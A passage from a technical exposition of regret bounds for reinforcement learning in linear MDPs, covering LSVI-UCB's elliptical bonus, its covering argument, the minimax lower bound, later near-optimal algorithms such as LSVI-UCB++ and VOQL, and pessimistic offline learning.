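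The cap at H keeps the bonuses from accumulating across steps, since the labels at step h include the bonus from step h+1, and the labels at step h+1 include the bonus from step h+2. Brantley and Kakade cap the estimate at the number of steps remaining, which is slightly tighter.

The first episode starts with no data, so ŵ_h = 0 and Λ_h = λI. Every feature vector in a linear MDP has length at least 1/√d, so with λ = 1 and β at least dH, the bonus of every state-action pair is at least H. Every value estimate therefore equals the cap, and the algorithm chooses arbitrarily among tied actions.

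### What the bonus measures

Suppose d = 2 and λ = 1, and the learner has observed the feature vector e₁ = (1, 0) 99 times and e₂ = (0, 1) three times. Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of observations in the direction φ.

| Feature vector φ | φᵀΛ⁻¹φ | Elliptical norm | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1/100 | 0.1 | 100 |
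| e₂ | 1/4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.065 | 0.255 | 15.4 |

In the 1,000-state example these are pairs with p = 0, p = 1 and p = 0.5. The learner has never tried a pair with p = 0.5, but the bonus there is only about half as large as at p = 1, because the data from p = 0 and p = 1 also reduce the uncertainty at p = 0.5. One more visit to e₂ lowers the norm of e₂ to 0.447 and that of (0.5, 0.5) to 0.229.

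With tabular features, Λ_h is diagonal and the elliptical norm of a state-action pair is 1/√(λ + n), where n is the number of earlier visits to that pair. The bonus then depends only on visit counts, as in older tabular algorithms, and visiting one pair does not reduce the bonus of any other pair.

In the repairable machine example, a learner that has never repaired a worn machine estimates the value of repair as 0, and without a bonus it would keep running the machine forever. With d = 4 tabular features, H = 3 and β = dH = 12, the bonus raises the estimate for the untried repair to the cap of 3. Running the machine has a true value of 1.4 at step 1, but its estimate drops below 3 only after more than 50 tries. Repair then has the higher estimate, so the learner tries it.

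### The guarantee

Take a linear MDP that satisfies the norm bounds, in the stronger form that controls ∫f dμ_h for every f. Set λ = 1 and β = c·dH√ι, where ι = log(2dT/δ) and c is a constant. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(K) ≤ C·√(d³H³T)·ι

for another constant C. Since T = KH, √(d³H³T) is the same as √(d³H⁴K). The bound contains neither S nor A, and it holds even if an adversary picks the starting state of each episode. Belomestny and colleagues restate the theorem unchanged in their 2026 survey.

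The proof shows that the regression error at every state-action pair is at most the bonus there, so the estimates are at least as high as the true values. An episode's loss is therefore at most twice the sum of the bonuses along its path, and these sums cannot stay large over many episodes.

### Where the proof needs linear transitions

Fix a step h and a function V, and suppose that the labels are r_i + V(s′_i). Each label is its mean, r_i + E[V(s′)] at the pair of episode i, plus noise ν_i = V(s′_i) − E[V(s′)]. The prediction at a pair with feature vector φ therefore has two parts:

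φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i (r_i + E[V(s′)]) + φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_iν_i

The first sum combines Bellman backups at pairs the learner has visited. The learner wants the backup at a pair it may never have visited. Linear transitions and rewards connect the two, because the backup at every pair equals φ_iᵀw for the same vector w = θ_h + ∫V dμ_h. The first part then becomes

φᵀΛ⁻¹(Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ)w = φᵀΛ⁻¹(Λ − λI)w = φᵀw − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w

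Here φᵀw is exactly the backup at the new pair. The other term is the ridge bias. When λ = 1, the norm bounds imply that its magnitude is at most 2H√d times the elliptical norm of φ.

This is the only step that needs linear transitions. The bound on the noise, the covering argument and the elliptical potential lemma hold in any MDP with bounded features. Suppose that in the 1,000-state example the chance of moving to states 501 to 1,000 were p(2−p) instead of p, and that V is 1 on those states and 0 elsewhere. After 10,000 visits to pairs with p = 0 and 10,000 to pairs with p = 1, the regression predicts about 0.5 at p = 0.5, where the true value is 0.75. The elliptical norm there is 0.007, so even β = 6 gives a bonus of only 0.04. The estimate is still too low after adding the bonus, and more data from p = 0 and p = 1 would only shrink the bonus.

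### Noise when the value function is fixed

The noise part is at most the elliptical norm of φ times the length of S_n = Σφ_iν_i, when the same matrix Λ⁻¹ measures that length:

|φᵀΛ⁻¹S_n| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)·√(S_nᵀΛ⁻¹S_n)

Ordinary concentration inequalities would bound S_n if someone had fixed the φ_i in advance. Here the learner chooses its actions in response to earlier noise. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011 an inequality that allows for this, known as self-normalised concentration. It requires that each φ_i be settled before its noise ν_i appears, that ν_i have mean zero given everything earlier, and that |ν_i| ≤ R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n at once,

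√(S_nᵀΛ_n⁻¹S_n) ≤ R√(d·log(1 + n/(λd)) + 2 log(1/δ))

When d = 1 and every φ_i equals 1, this implies that the average of n noise terms is of order R√(log n/n), the usual rate for an average.

The proof starts with a fixed vector u and the quantity

M_n(u) = exp(uᵀS_n/R − ½uᵀ(Σφ_iφ_iᵀ)u)

which equals 1 before any data arrive. Its expected value never rises from one observation to the next, because noise of size at most R satisfies E[exp(xν/R)] ≤ exp(x²/2) for every number x. Averaging M_n(u) over a normal distribution for u with covariance I/λ preserves this property and gives

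√(det(λI)/det Λ_n)·exp(S_nᵀΛ_n⁻¹S_n/(2R²))

A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. Taking logarithms gives a bound on S_nᵀΛ_n⁻¹S_n, and substituting det Λ_n ≤ (λ + n/d)^d gives the stated form.

For a fixed V with values between 0 and H, we can take R = H. The noise and the ridge bias are then both of order H√d times the elliptical norm. Jamieson observes that β of order H√d would be enough if V were fixed.

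### Value functions that depend on the data

The learner's V̂_{h+1} depends on s′_i, because that state influenced the learner's action at step h+1 of episode i, and that action entered the regression that produced V̂_{h+1}. The noise term V̂_{h+1}(s′_i) − E[V̂_{h+1}(s′)] therefore need not have mean zero. Unlike a planner with a simulator, an online learner can't avoid this by reserving fresh data for each step, because its policy in every later episode depends on all the earlier data.

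Jin and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds for all the functions the algorithm could produce. Every V̂ has the form

V(s) = min{max_a [φ(s,a)ᵀw + √(φ(s,a)ᵀBφ(s,a))], H}, with B = β²Λ⁻¹

so a vector w and a d-by-d matrix B determine it. Two such functions with parameters (w, B) and (w′, B′) differ at any state by at most

‖w − w′‖ + √‖B − B′‖

where ‖B − B′‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. The maximum over actions adds nothing to this distance. If two functions differ by at most η for every action, then their maxima differ by at most η too. The number of actions therefore never enters the count.

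A grid of vectors and a grid of matrices then give a finite list of N functions, called a cover, such that every possible V̂ lies within η of one on the list. The vectors have d entries and the matrices d², so log N is about d², up to logarithmic factors. We apply the bound for fixed functions to each function on the list with failure probability δ/N, so the total failure probability is at most δ. This replaces log(1/δ) in the bound with log(N/δ), which is of order d². Choosing η = dH/K keeps the effect of rounding V̂ to the list within order dH.

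The bonus therefore needs β of order dH instead of H√d. For d = H = 10, K = 100,000 and β = 100, log N is about 2,800, of which about 2,600 comes from the matrices. The list has about 10^1,200 functions, but the bound on the noise depends on the list's size only through its logarithm, so it rises from about 10H to about 76H before rounding.

The choice of β in this argument depends on itself, because β is a parameter of the functions in the cover. Raising β enlarges the cover, which requires a larger β. But log N grows only logarithmically with β, so β = c·dH√ι meets this requirement when the constant c is large enough.

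Researchers still use the same covering argument. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) covers the bonus functions for every matrix Λ that could arise when several learners interact. In *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025), each estimate combines five functions of the basic kind, which multiplies log N by a constant and leaves it of order d². *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) uses least-squares value iteration for three learning tasks and counts the elements of a cover for each.

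Linear mixture MDPs, whose only unknown is a single vector θ, don't need a cover. RL Theory's lecture notes *Featurized MDPs* present an algorithm for them with regret of order dH²√K, which is smaller by a factor of √d. The algorithm labels each transition with the value function it had before the episode, so the noise has mean zero. Labels from different episodes can still be used to estimate the same θ, whereas in a linear MDP the unknown vector θ_h + ∫V dμ_h changes whenever V does. However, the algorithm for the mixture model has to sum over all next states to compute its features.

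### Why the estimates are too high

Write b_h(s,a) for the bonus. From here on, assume that the regression error is at most b_h(s,a) at every pair, step and episode, which holds with high probability:

|φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h − r_h(s,a) − E[V̂_{h+1}(s′)]| ≤ b_h(s,a)

Then Q̂_h(s,a) ≥ Q\*_h(s,a) everywhere, a property known as optimism. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where V̂_{H+1} and V\*_{H+1} are both 0. If V̂_{h+1} ≥ V\*_{h+1} in every state, then

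φᵀŵ_h + b_h ≥ r_h + E[V̂_{h+1}(s′)] ≥ r_h + E[V\*_{h+1}(s′)] = Q\*_h

The inequality still holds after capping the left side at H, because Q\*_h is never above H. Taking the maximum over actions gives V̂_h ≥ V\*_h, and the same argument then applies to step h − 1.

Optimism makes the regret measurable. The learner doesn't know V\*, so it can't tell how far its policy π falls short. But V\*_1 − V^π_1 is at most V̂_1 − V^π_1, and both V̂ and V^π describe the same actions. At a state s where π takes the action a,

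V̂_h(s) − V^π_h(s) = [Q̂_h(s,a) − r_h(s,a) − E V̂_{h+1}(s′)] + E[V̂_{h+1}(s′) − V^π_{h+1}(s′)]

The bracket is at most 2b_h(s,a), one bonus for the regression error and one for the bonus that the learner added. Unrolling the recursion to the end of the episode gives

V\*_1 − V^π_1 ≤ 2·E_π[b_1 + … + b_H]

An episode can therefore have large regret only if its policy is likely to visit state-action pairs with large bonuses, and those visits supply the data that shrink the bonuses.

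The bound averages over all the paths that π might take, but the learner observes only one path in each episode. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for sums of mean-zero terms, the gaps between the averages and the observed paths sum to at most order H√T over K episodes, which is smaller than the rest of the regret bound.

### The elliptical potential lemma

The proof still has to bound the sum of the bonuses that the learner meets. The earlier bound on the squared elliptical norms at a step h, in a slightly sharper form, holds for λ ≥ 1 and any feature vectors φ_1, …, φ_K of length at most 1, with Λ_k built from those before φ_k:

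Σ_k φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k ≤ 2d·log(1 + K/(λd))

The proof follows the determinant of Λ_k. Adding one observation multiplies it by a factor that contains the squared elliptical norm:

det(Λ_k + φ_kφ_kᵀ) = det(Λ_k)·(1 + φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k)

A visit increases the determinant more when the existing data cover its direction less. In the example with diagonal entries 100 and 4, the determinant is 400. Another visit to e₁ would raise it to 404, a visit to (0.5, 0.5) to 426, or a visit to e₂ to 500.

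Write u_k for φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k. Multiplying the factors for all K episodes and taking logarithms gives

Σ_k log(1 + u_k) = log(det Λ_{K+1}/det(λI))

Each u_k lies between 0 and 1, because every feature vector has norm at most 1 and Λ_k is at least the identity. On that range u ≤ 2 log(1 + u), so the sum of the u_k is at most twice the right-hand side. The eigenvalues of Λ_{K+1} add up to at most λd + K, since each observation adds ‖φ_k‖² ≤ 1 to the trace. A product of d positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are equal, so det Λ_{K+1} ≤ (λ + K/d)^d. Dividing by det(λI) = λ^d gives the lemma.

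For d = 10, λ = 1 and K = 100,000, the sum is at most 184, so fewer than 740 of the 100,000 episodes can have an elliptical norm of 0.5 or more at a given step. The lemma holds for any choice of actions, so the learner does not have to plan for this.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the norms is at most √K times the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is at most of order √(dK).

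### Where each power of d and H comes from

Adding the bonuses over all steps and episodes gives

Regret(K) ≤ 2β·H·√(2dK·ι) + order H√T

With β of order dH, the main term is dH·H·√(dK) = √(d³H⁴K). Its factors come from these sources:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Labels of size up to H | H in β |
| Noise in d directions | √d in β |
| Cover of d-by-d matrices | raises √d in β to d |
| Bonuses at H steps per episode | H |
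| Elliptical potential lemma | √(dK) |
| Product | d^(3/2)·H²·√K |

When H = 1, the labels are just rewards, so there is no estimated value function to cover. Then β is of order √d and the regret is of order d√K, the rate for linear bandits. The extra √d when H > 1 therefore comes entirely from the cover. Later algorithms remove this factor, so it isn't inherent in linear MDPs.

When the starting state is always the same, the regret bound gives a sample complexity of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, or d³H⁵/ε² transitions. (Jin and colleagues state d³H⁴/ε² transitions, a factor of H less than their regret bound implies.) Least-squares value iteration with a simulator needs d²H⁵/ε² transitions, so exploration increases the bound by only a factor of d. For the robot arm with 120 features, H = 20 and ε = 1, the bound is about 6 × 10^12 transitions with exploration and 5 × 10^10 with a simulator.

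### When the bound becomes informative

A learner can lose at most H per episode, so its regret never exceeds HK. The bound √(d³H⁴K) improves on this only when K exceeds d³H². For d = H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes 100,000 episodes, or a million steps. The bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per episode, out of a possible 10, only after a billion episodes.

With the logarithmic factor ι included and δ = 0.01, the bound doesn't fall below HK until about 80 million episodes, even if the constant C is 1. The bound is worst-case, and the regret in a particular MDP can be much smaller.

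The threshold d³H² also depends heavily on the choice of features. In the 1,000-state example with H = 3, it is 72 episodes with the two features (1−p, p), but 7 × 10^10 episodes with tabular features, for which d is 2,000. The best tabular algorithm needs only about SAH = 6,000 episodes to beat the trivial bound, so LSVI-UCB is a poor choice when no compact features exist.

### Running time

At each step of each episode, the learner updates Λ_h⁻¹ for one new observation with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which takes about d² operations. Computing the labels takes far more, because each label contains V̂_{h+1}(s′_i), a maximum over A actions, and the bonus for each action takes about d² operations. With up to K recorded transitions, the labels take about d²AK operations per step and d²AKT in total. The learner also stores the feature vectors of every action in every state it has visited,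 which takes about dAT numbers, plus d²H for the matrices.

For d = H = A = 10 and 100,000 episodes, the total is 10^14 operations, which take 100 seconds at 10^12 operations per second. Since T = KH, the total grows with the square of the number of episodes K. At the same speed, 80 million episodes would take about two years.

RL Theory gives a much shorter time, about Hd² + HAd per episode, but the learner must compute each label once and keep it. LSVI-UCB instead recomputes all labels with the current V̂. Old labels come from different value functions, and regression can give some of them negative weight. When the earlier planner predicted the value at p = 0 from averages at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, the average at 0.6 had weight −2. An old label there that is too high by 0.1 would lower the prediction at p = 0 by 0.2, so the proof of optimism no longer works when old labels are kept.

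The computing time depends on A because the algorithm compares the actions one at a time to find the best one in a state. The regret depends on how many directions of feature space the learner has yet to explore, not on A, since a visit to one action also reduces the bonuses of other actions with similar features.

The bonus makes this search harder when there are very many actions. Without the bonus, a planner can optimise each of the robot arm's motors separately if φ is linear in their settings. The elliptical norm in the bonus depends on the settings jointly, so an exploring learner may have to compare all ten million combinations.

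## Closing the gap to the best possible regret

LSVI-UCB has regret of order √(d³H⁴K), which is √(dH) times the best possible order, d√(H³K). For d = H = 10, that is a factor of 10. Achieving the optimal order would also reduce the number of episodes needed for the regret bound to fall below the trivial bound HK, from d³H² = 100,000 to d²H = 1,000. In late 2022 two groups found fast algorithms with the optimal order, but they proved this regret bound only for enormous K.

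### The lower bound

Tabular MDPs are linear MDPs with d = SA, so the tabular lower bound also applies to linear MDPs, but it gives only √(dH³K). *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) makes this comparison and proves a larger lower bound using hard linear MDPs with three states.

The bound d√(H³K) comes from Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*. In their hard example, the learner starts at one end of a chain of states. At each step it chooses an action a, which is a list of d−1 signs, so there are 2^(d−1) actions. With probability

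1/H + Δ⟨v_h, a⟩

it jumps to a goal state, which pays a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode. Otherwise it moves one place along the chain and earns nothing. The learner doesn't know v_h, a different list of d−1 signs for each step. The best action copies v_h, and each wrong sign lowers the chance of a jump by 2Δ.

A jump has a probability of about 1/H, so its variance is also about 1/H, and detecting a change of size Δ takes about 1/(HΔ²) episodes. If Δ is of order 1/√(HK), detection takes about K episodes, so the learner gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong throughout. The first half of an episode has about dH/2 signs, and each wrong one loses about ΔH in reward. The loss is therefore of order dH²Δ per episode, or d√(H³K) over K episodes. The learner usually reaches these choices, since it is still on the chain after H/2 steps with probability of about 0.6. The theorem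 requires d ≥ 4, H ≥ 3 and K of at least (d−1)²H/2, which is 405 for d = H = 10.

At each step the learner faces a linear bandit, but the standard hard bandit uses a itself as the feature vector. In a linear MDP, a and −a can't both be feature vectors, because all feature vectors must lie on a hyperplane that misses the origin. Zhou and colleagues prove the bound for linear mixture MDPs and then rewrite the example as a linear MDP by adding constant coordinates:

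φ(chain state, a) = (α, βa, 0), φ(goal) = (0, 0, 1)

Here α and β are constants that give the vectors length 1. The signed measures for the middle coordinates move mass between the next chain state and the goal, so their total mass is 0. The measures have total masses (1/α, 0, 1), and every feature vector has inner product 1 with this vector. The rewritten example has d + 1 features, which doesn't change the order of the bound.

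*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* adds a constant coordinate to sign vectors in the same way, but the actions in its construction affect only the rewards, whereas in the chain one choice can determine the rewards of all later steps. Its lower bound is of order d√(HK), smaller by a factor of H.

### The two sources of the extra factor

LSVI-UCB multiplies the elliptical norm by a coefficient β of order dH. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Hu, Chen and Huang (2022) trace the √(dH) gap to the size of β. The √d comes from the cover over value functions, and the √H comes from treating the noise in every label as if it had size H, the largest possible value.

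The standard deviation of a label is rarely as large as H. Over an episode, the variances of the next state's value add up to at most order H², as in the analysis of planning with a simulator. The average variance per step is therefore at most order H, so a typical standard deviation is at most order √H. For H = 10, that is about 3 instead of 10.

### Weighting observations by their variance

Suppose a learner has 200 noisy measurements of the same number, 100 with standard deviation 1 and 100 with standard deviation 5. The plain average has a standard error of 0.25. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance lowers this to 0.10. Weighted ridge regression does the same in d dimensions:

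ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i y_i/σ_i², where Λ = λI + Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ/σ_i²

Here σ_i² is an upper estimate of the variance of label y_i.

The proof benefits from the weights only if its noise bound depends on the variance. The self-normalised inequality behind LSVI-UCB gives a bound of order R√d for noise of size at most R. Zhou and colleagues prove a Bernstein-type version, which gives a bound of order σ√d + R when the noise also has standard deviation σ. After the learner divides each label by σ_i, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 1, so β can be of order √d if the R term stays small.

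By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the bonuses over all steps and episodes is then at most of order

β · √(dH) · √(Σσ_i²) = √d · √(dH) · √(H²K) = d√(H³K)

where √(dH) comes from applying the elliptical potential lemma at each of the H steps.

The learner also has to estimate the variances. The variance of V at the next state is E[V²] − (E[V])². Both V and V² are bounded functions of the next state, so in a linear MDP both expectations are linear in φ. The learner therefore runs one regression with labels V̂(s′) and another with labels V̂(s′)². In the 1,000-state example, if V is 1 on states 1 to 500 and 0 on the others, E[V] and E[V²] are both 1 − p, and the variance is p(1−p), which is not linear in the features.

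A label with a very small estimated variance would get a very large weight, so the learner sets a minimum for σ_i. Zhou and colleagues use H/√d, which keeps the R term at √d. But this minimum can add H³K/d to the sum of the variances, which is more than H²K when d < H. Their algorithm for linear mixture MDPs therefore reaches the optimal order only when d ≥ H and K is large. Later algorithms set the minimum variance to H and raise it where the elliptical norm is large, so that a rare, extreme label has little influence in a direction with few data.

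### Splitting off the optimal value function

The weights alone don't remove the √d that comes from the cover. He, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, remove it by writing the estimate as

V̂ = V\* + (V̂ − V\*)

and bounding the noise of each part separately. Since V\* doesn't depend on the data, its noise needs no cover, and a β of order √d is enough. The difference V̂ − V\* does depend on the data, but it shrinks as the learner improves, and its noise shrinks with it.

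The learner can't compute V̂ − V\* because it doesn't know V\*, so it also keeps a pessimistic estimate V̌, built by the same regression with a bonus subtracted instead of added. With high probability V̌ ≤ V\* ≤ V̂, so V̂ − V̌ is an upper bound on V̂ − V\*. The learner adds a multiple of this bound to σ_i², large enough that the variance of V̂ − V\* is at most σ_i²/(d³H).

The number d³H is the order of log N, where N is the size of the cover this algorithm needs. After weighting, the noise of V̂ − V\* is therefore at most of order

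√(log N/(d³H)) = 1

which is smaller than the √d for V\*. The cover still has a cost, because σ_i² is too large until V̂ and V̌ are close. This adds to the regret, but by an amount that does not grow with K, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Updating the estimate rarely

The learner fixes the weight σ_i when it records transition i, but later recomputes the labels with newer estimates V̂, so the recorded variance must remain large enough for all of these estimates. He et al. ensure this by setting each new Q̂ to the minimum of the newly computed value and the previous Q̂, so V̂ − V\* never increases.

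Taking the minimum makes the cover larger. After l updates, Q̂ is a minimum of l functions, each with its own weight vector and matrix, so log N is about ld². If the learner updated Q̂ in every episode, log N would grow in proportion to K and ruin the bound. The learner therefore updates Q̂ only when the determinant of Λ_h has at least doubled at some step h since the last update. Between updates, the outdated matrix makes the elliptical norm at most √2 times too large.

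The determinant can double only about d log₂(1 + KH/d) times at each step. For d = H = 10 and K = 100,000, that allows at most about 1,700 updates over all steps. In general, the number of updates is about dH, up to a logarithmic factor, which gives the d³H above.

Rare updates also save computing time. The total is about d⁴H³AK operations, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d²HAK² for LSVI-UCB. The new total grows linearly in K and is smaller once K exceeds d²H², which is 10,000 episodes for d = H = 10.

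A new policy can be hard to deploy, for instance in a recommendation system or a hospital. *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (Qiao, Yin and Wang, 2023) proves that an algorithm needs at least order dH policy changes for its regret to grow more slowly than K. The proof is for Bellman-complete problems, a wider class than linear MDPs, and generalises earlier results for linear MDPs. The paper's algorithm has no bonus and is optimistic only about the starting state, so its cover doesn't have to include d-by-d matrices. In a linear MDP its regret is d√(H⁴K), a factor of √H above the optimum, but each update requires solving a difficult optimisation problem.

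*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization and Offline Estimation* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reduces the number of updates much further. It assumes two subroutines, one that fits a model to recorded episodes and one that finds the best policy for a given model and objective. If the learner knows K in advance, it calls each subroutine only about H log log K times, even with infinitely many states and actions. However, its regret in linear MDPs grows like K^(3/4) instead of √K. For a million episodes, K^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √K is 1,000. Each call may also take a lot of computation, which the number of calls doesn't reflect.

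### LSVI-UCB++, VOQL and a flawed proof

The algorithm by He and colleagues, LSVI-UCB++, combines all these changes. Its regret is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most

d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸

The analysis assumes that the learner knows the rewards, but extends to unknown linear rewards.

Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022) independently reached the same leading term in *VOQL*. Their algorithm also works with nonlinear function classes. For linear MDPs, they state its regret as d√(HT) + d⁶H⁵, where T is the number of episodes and the total reward of an episode is at most 1. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the bound becomes H times larger, d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶.

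Hu and colleagues had published an optimal bound earlier in 2022, for an algorithm called LSVI-UCB+, but their proof contained an error. To keep the recorded variances valid, they used an extra "over-optimistic" value function that was supposed to stay above all later estimates. One step of the proof required the expected value of an earlier ordinary estimate V̂ to be at least that of a later one. They inferred this because the earlier over-optimistic function was above the later estimate, but that doesn't imply that the earlier V̂ was too. A variance recorded early could therefore be too small for later episodes.

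Both other groups found the error. VOQL keeps an over-optimistic function but fits it by unweighted regression and, in certain rounds, uses it directly to choose actions. Hu and colleagues replaced their over-optimistic function with the rare updates of LSVI-UCB++. Their corrected paper credits the other two groups with the first optimal bounds.

The leading term d√(H³K) matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so for large K no algorithm for linear MDPs can improve the worst-case regret's order in d, H or K.

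### Why the optimal bound takes so long to apply

For d = H = 10, the d⁷H⁸ term in the regret bound for LSVI-UCB++ is 10^15, so the bound falls below the trivial bound HK only when K exceeds 10^14. With the leading term alone, K would only need to exceed 1,000.

The large term comes from the variance estimates. He et al. bound the sum of the σ_i² by H²K + d^10.5·H^16. For d = H = 10, the d^10.5·H^16 term is larger until K reaches about 3 × 10^24. The pessimistic estimate V̌ still uses a bonus large enough for a union bound over a full cover, with a multiplier about dH times larger than β. The gap between V̂ and V̌ is therefore wide at first, and the learner multiplies it by a factor of order d³H² before adding it to the variance estimate.

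*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) gives a tighter analysis of a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++. An intermediate step of the proof bounds the expected regret by d√(H³L) + d⁶H⁵, where L is the number of episodes in which the learner takes a suboptimal action. Since L is at most K, this also gives a worst-case bound with a smaller second term.

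The table compares the bounds for d = H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of episodes after which each bound is lower than LSVI-UCB's.

| Bound | Regret | Beats HK after | Beats LSVI-UCB after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | 10^5 | – |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ | 10^14 | 10^23 |
| VOQL, rescaled | d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁶ | 10^11 | 10^17 |
| LSVI-UCB++, 2026 analysis | d√(H³K) + d⁶H⁵ | 10^10 | 10^15 |
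| Leading term alone | d√(H³K) | 10^3 | at once |

For any realistic number of episodes, the older algorithm has the better proven guarantee. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than the other algorithms they tested. The tabular algorithm in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* has a near-optimal guarantee from the first episode, but the bounds for linear MDPs are still far from that.

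### Regret when the best action is clearly better

The lower bound d√(H³K) uses MDPs in which the difference between good and bad actions shrinks as K grows. In a fixed MDP, the difference stays the same, and the learner eventually detects it. The gap of an action is

V\*_h(s) − Q\*_h(s,a)

and Δ_min is the smallest gap that is not zero. For the repairable machine, Δ_min is 0.2, the loss from running a worn machine at step 2 instead of repairing it.

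*Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) showed that the expected regret of LSVI-UCB is at most d³H⁵/Δ_min up to logarithmic factors, so it grows with K no faster than a power of log K. The paper also gave a lower bound of order dH/Δ_min, using the chain example with K chosen to match a given gap.

For LSVI-UCB++, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound of d²H³/Δ_min + d⁶H⁵. Their proof looks at each of the L episodes with a suboptimal action and takes the first such action. Let X be the sum, over these episodes, of the difference between the learner's estimate for that action and the value it actually obtains. The regret is at most X in expectation. The estimates are optimistic, so each difference is at least Δ_min, and therefore L ≤ X/Δ_min. The analysis of the bonuses also gives X ≤ d√(H³L) + d⁶H⁵. Substituting the first inequality into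 the second gives

X ≤ d√(H³X/Δ_min) + d⁶H⁵

and solving for X gives the bound.

The improvement again depends on the second term. For d = H = 10 and Δ_min = 0.2, the main term is 500,000, but the second term, d⁶H⁵, is 10¹¹. The older bound for LSVI-UCB is 5 × 10⁸, which is still lower. The new bound is lower only when Δ_min is below about 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that any algorithm has expected regret of at least order

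dH³ log K/Δ_min

in some linear MDP with d ≥ 7, H ≥ 8 and Δ_min ≤ H/4, provided that K is at least (dH³/Δ_min²)². Both the factor H³ and the growth with log K are therefore unavoidable. Some earlier papers prove high-probability bounds that don't grow with K, but this is no contradiction. Turning such a bound into one on expected regret requires a failure probability of about 1/K, which brings log K back.

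The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of d, up to logarithms. A rough count suggests where this factor comes from. With noise of size H, distinguishing two actions in one direction of feature space takes about H² log K/Δ_min² tries. Each try adds Δ_min to the regret, and there are d directions at each of H steps, so the total regret is about dH³ log K/Δ_min. An optimistic algorithm keeps trying an action until its bonus falls below the gap. The bonus contains a factor of √d to cover errors in all directions at once, so the algorithm needs d times as many tries.

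Zhang and colleagues show that for any algorithm that combines ridge regression with an elliptical bonus, including LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++, there is a linear MDP in which its expected regret is at least order d²H³/Δ_min once K is large enough. An algorithm that removes the extra factor of d and reaches dH³/Δ_min, if one exists, would therefore have to explore differently.

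## Recorded data, unknown rewards and changing rewards

The regression in LSVI-UCB can estimate a Bellman backup for any linear reward, using data from any source. It therefore still works when the learner can't explore, doesn't yet know the reward, or faces a reward that changes between episodes. The learner's use of the elliptical norm changes with the setting.

### Learning from recorded data

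Suppose a hospital has records of K courses of treatment and can't experiment on new patients. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, adapt LSVI-UCB to this setting by changing a sign. The learner subtracts the elliptical term instead of adding it:

Q̂_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h − β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s,a))

It limits the result to between 0 and the number of steps remaining, and takes the action with the largest Q̂_h. It runs this "pessimistic value iteration" once, on the whole record. The doctors may have chosen treatments by any rule, even one that changed with earlier results, but the rewards and next states must follow the MDP. A doctor who reserves a drug for patients who look sicker than their files suggest breaks this condition.

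Suppose the earlier data, with 99 observations of e₁ and three of e₂, come from a one-step problem where e₁ and e₂ are actions with rewards of 0 or 1. Action e₁ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and did so 60 times out of 99. Action e₂ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, but did so all three times, which has probability 1/8. With λ = 1 and β = dH = 2, the estimates are as follows.

| Action | True mean | Regression estimate | With bonus | With penalty |
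|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| e₂ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (capped) | 0 (cut off) |

The plain estimate and the bonus both favour e₂, the worse action. A learner with a fixed record can't correct this mistake by trying e₂ again, as an exploring learner soon would, but the penalty makes it choose e₁. With more actions, the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value. Among 1,000 equally good actions with one observation each and normal noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is about 3.2 too high on average.

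### Why the record only has to cover the best policy

As before, we assume that the regression error is at most the penalty b_h at every state-action pair. Then Q̂_h never exceeds the true backup r_h + E[V̂_{h+1}]. By induction backwards from the last step, the learner's policy π̂ earns at least what the learner predicts, so V̂ ≤ V^π̂. The shortfall V\* − V^π̂ is therefore at most V\* − V̂.

Q̂_h is also at most 2b_h below the backup, and V̂_h(s) is at least Q̂_h(s,a) for the action a that the best policy π\* takes. Therefore

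V\*_h(s) − V̂_h(s) ≤ 2b_h(s,a) + E[V\*_{h+1}(s′) − V̂_{h+1}(s′)]

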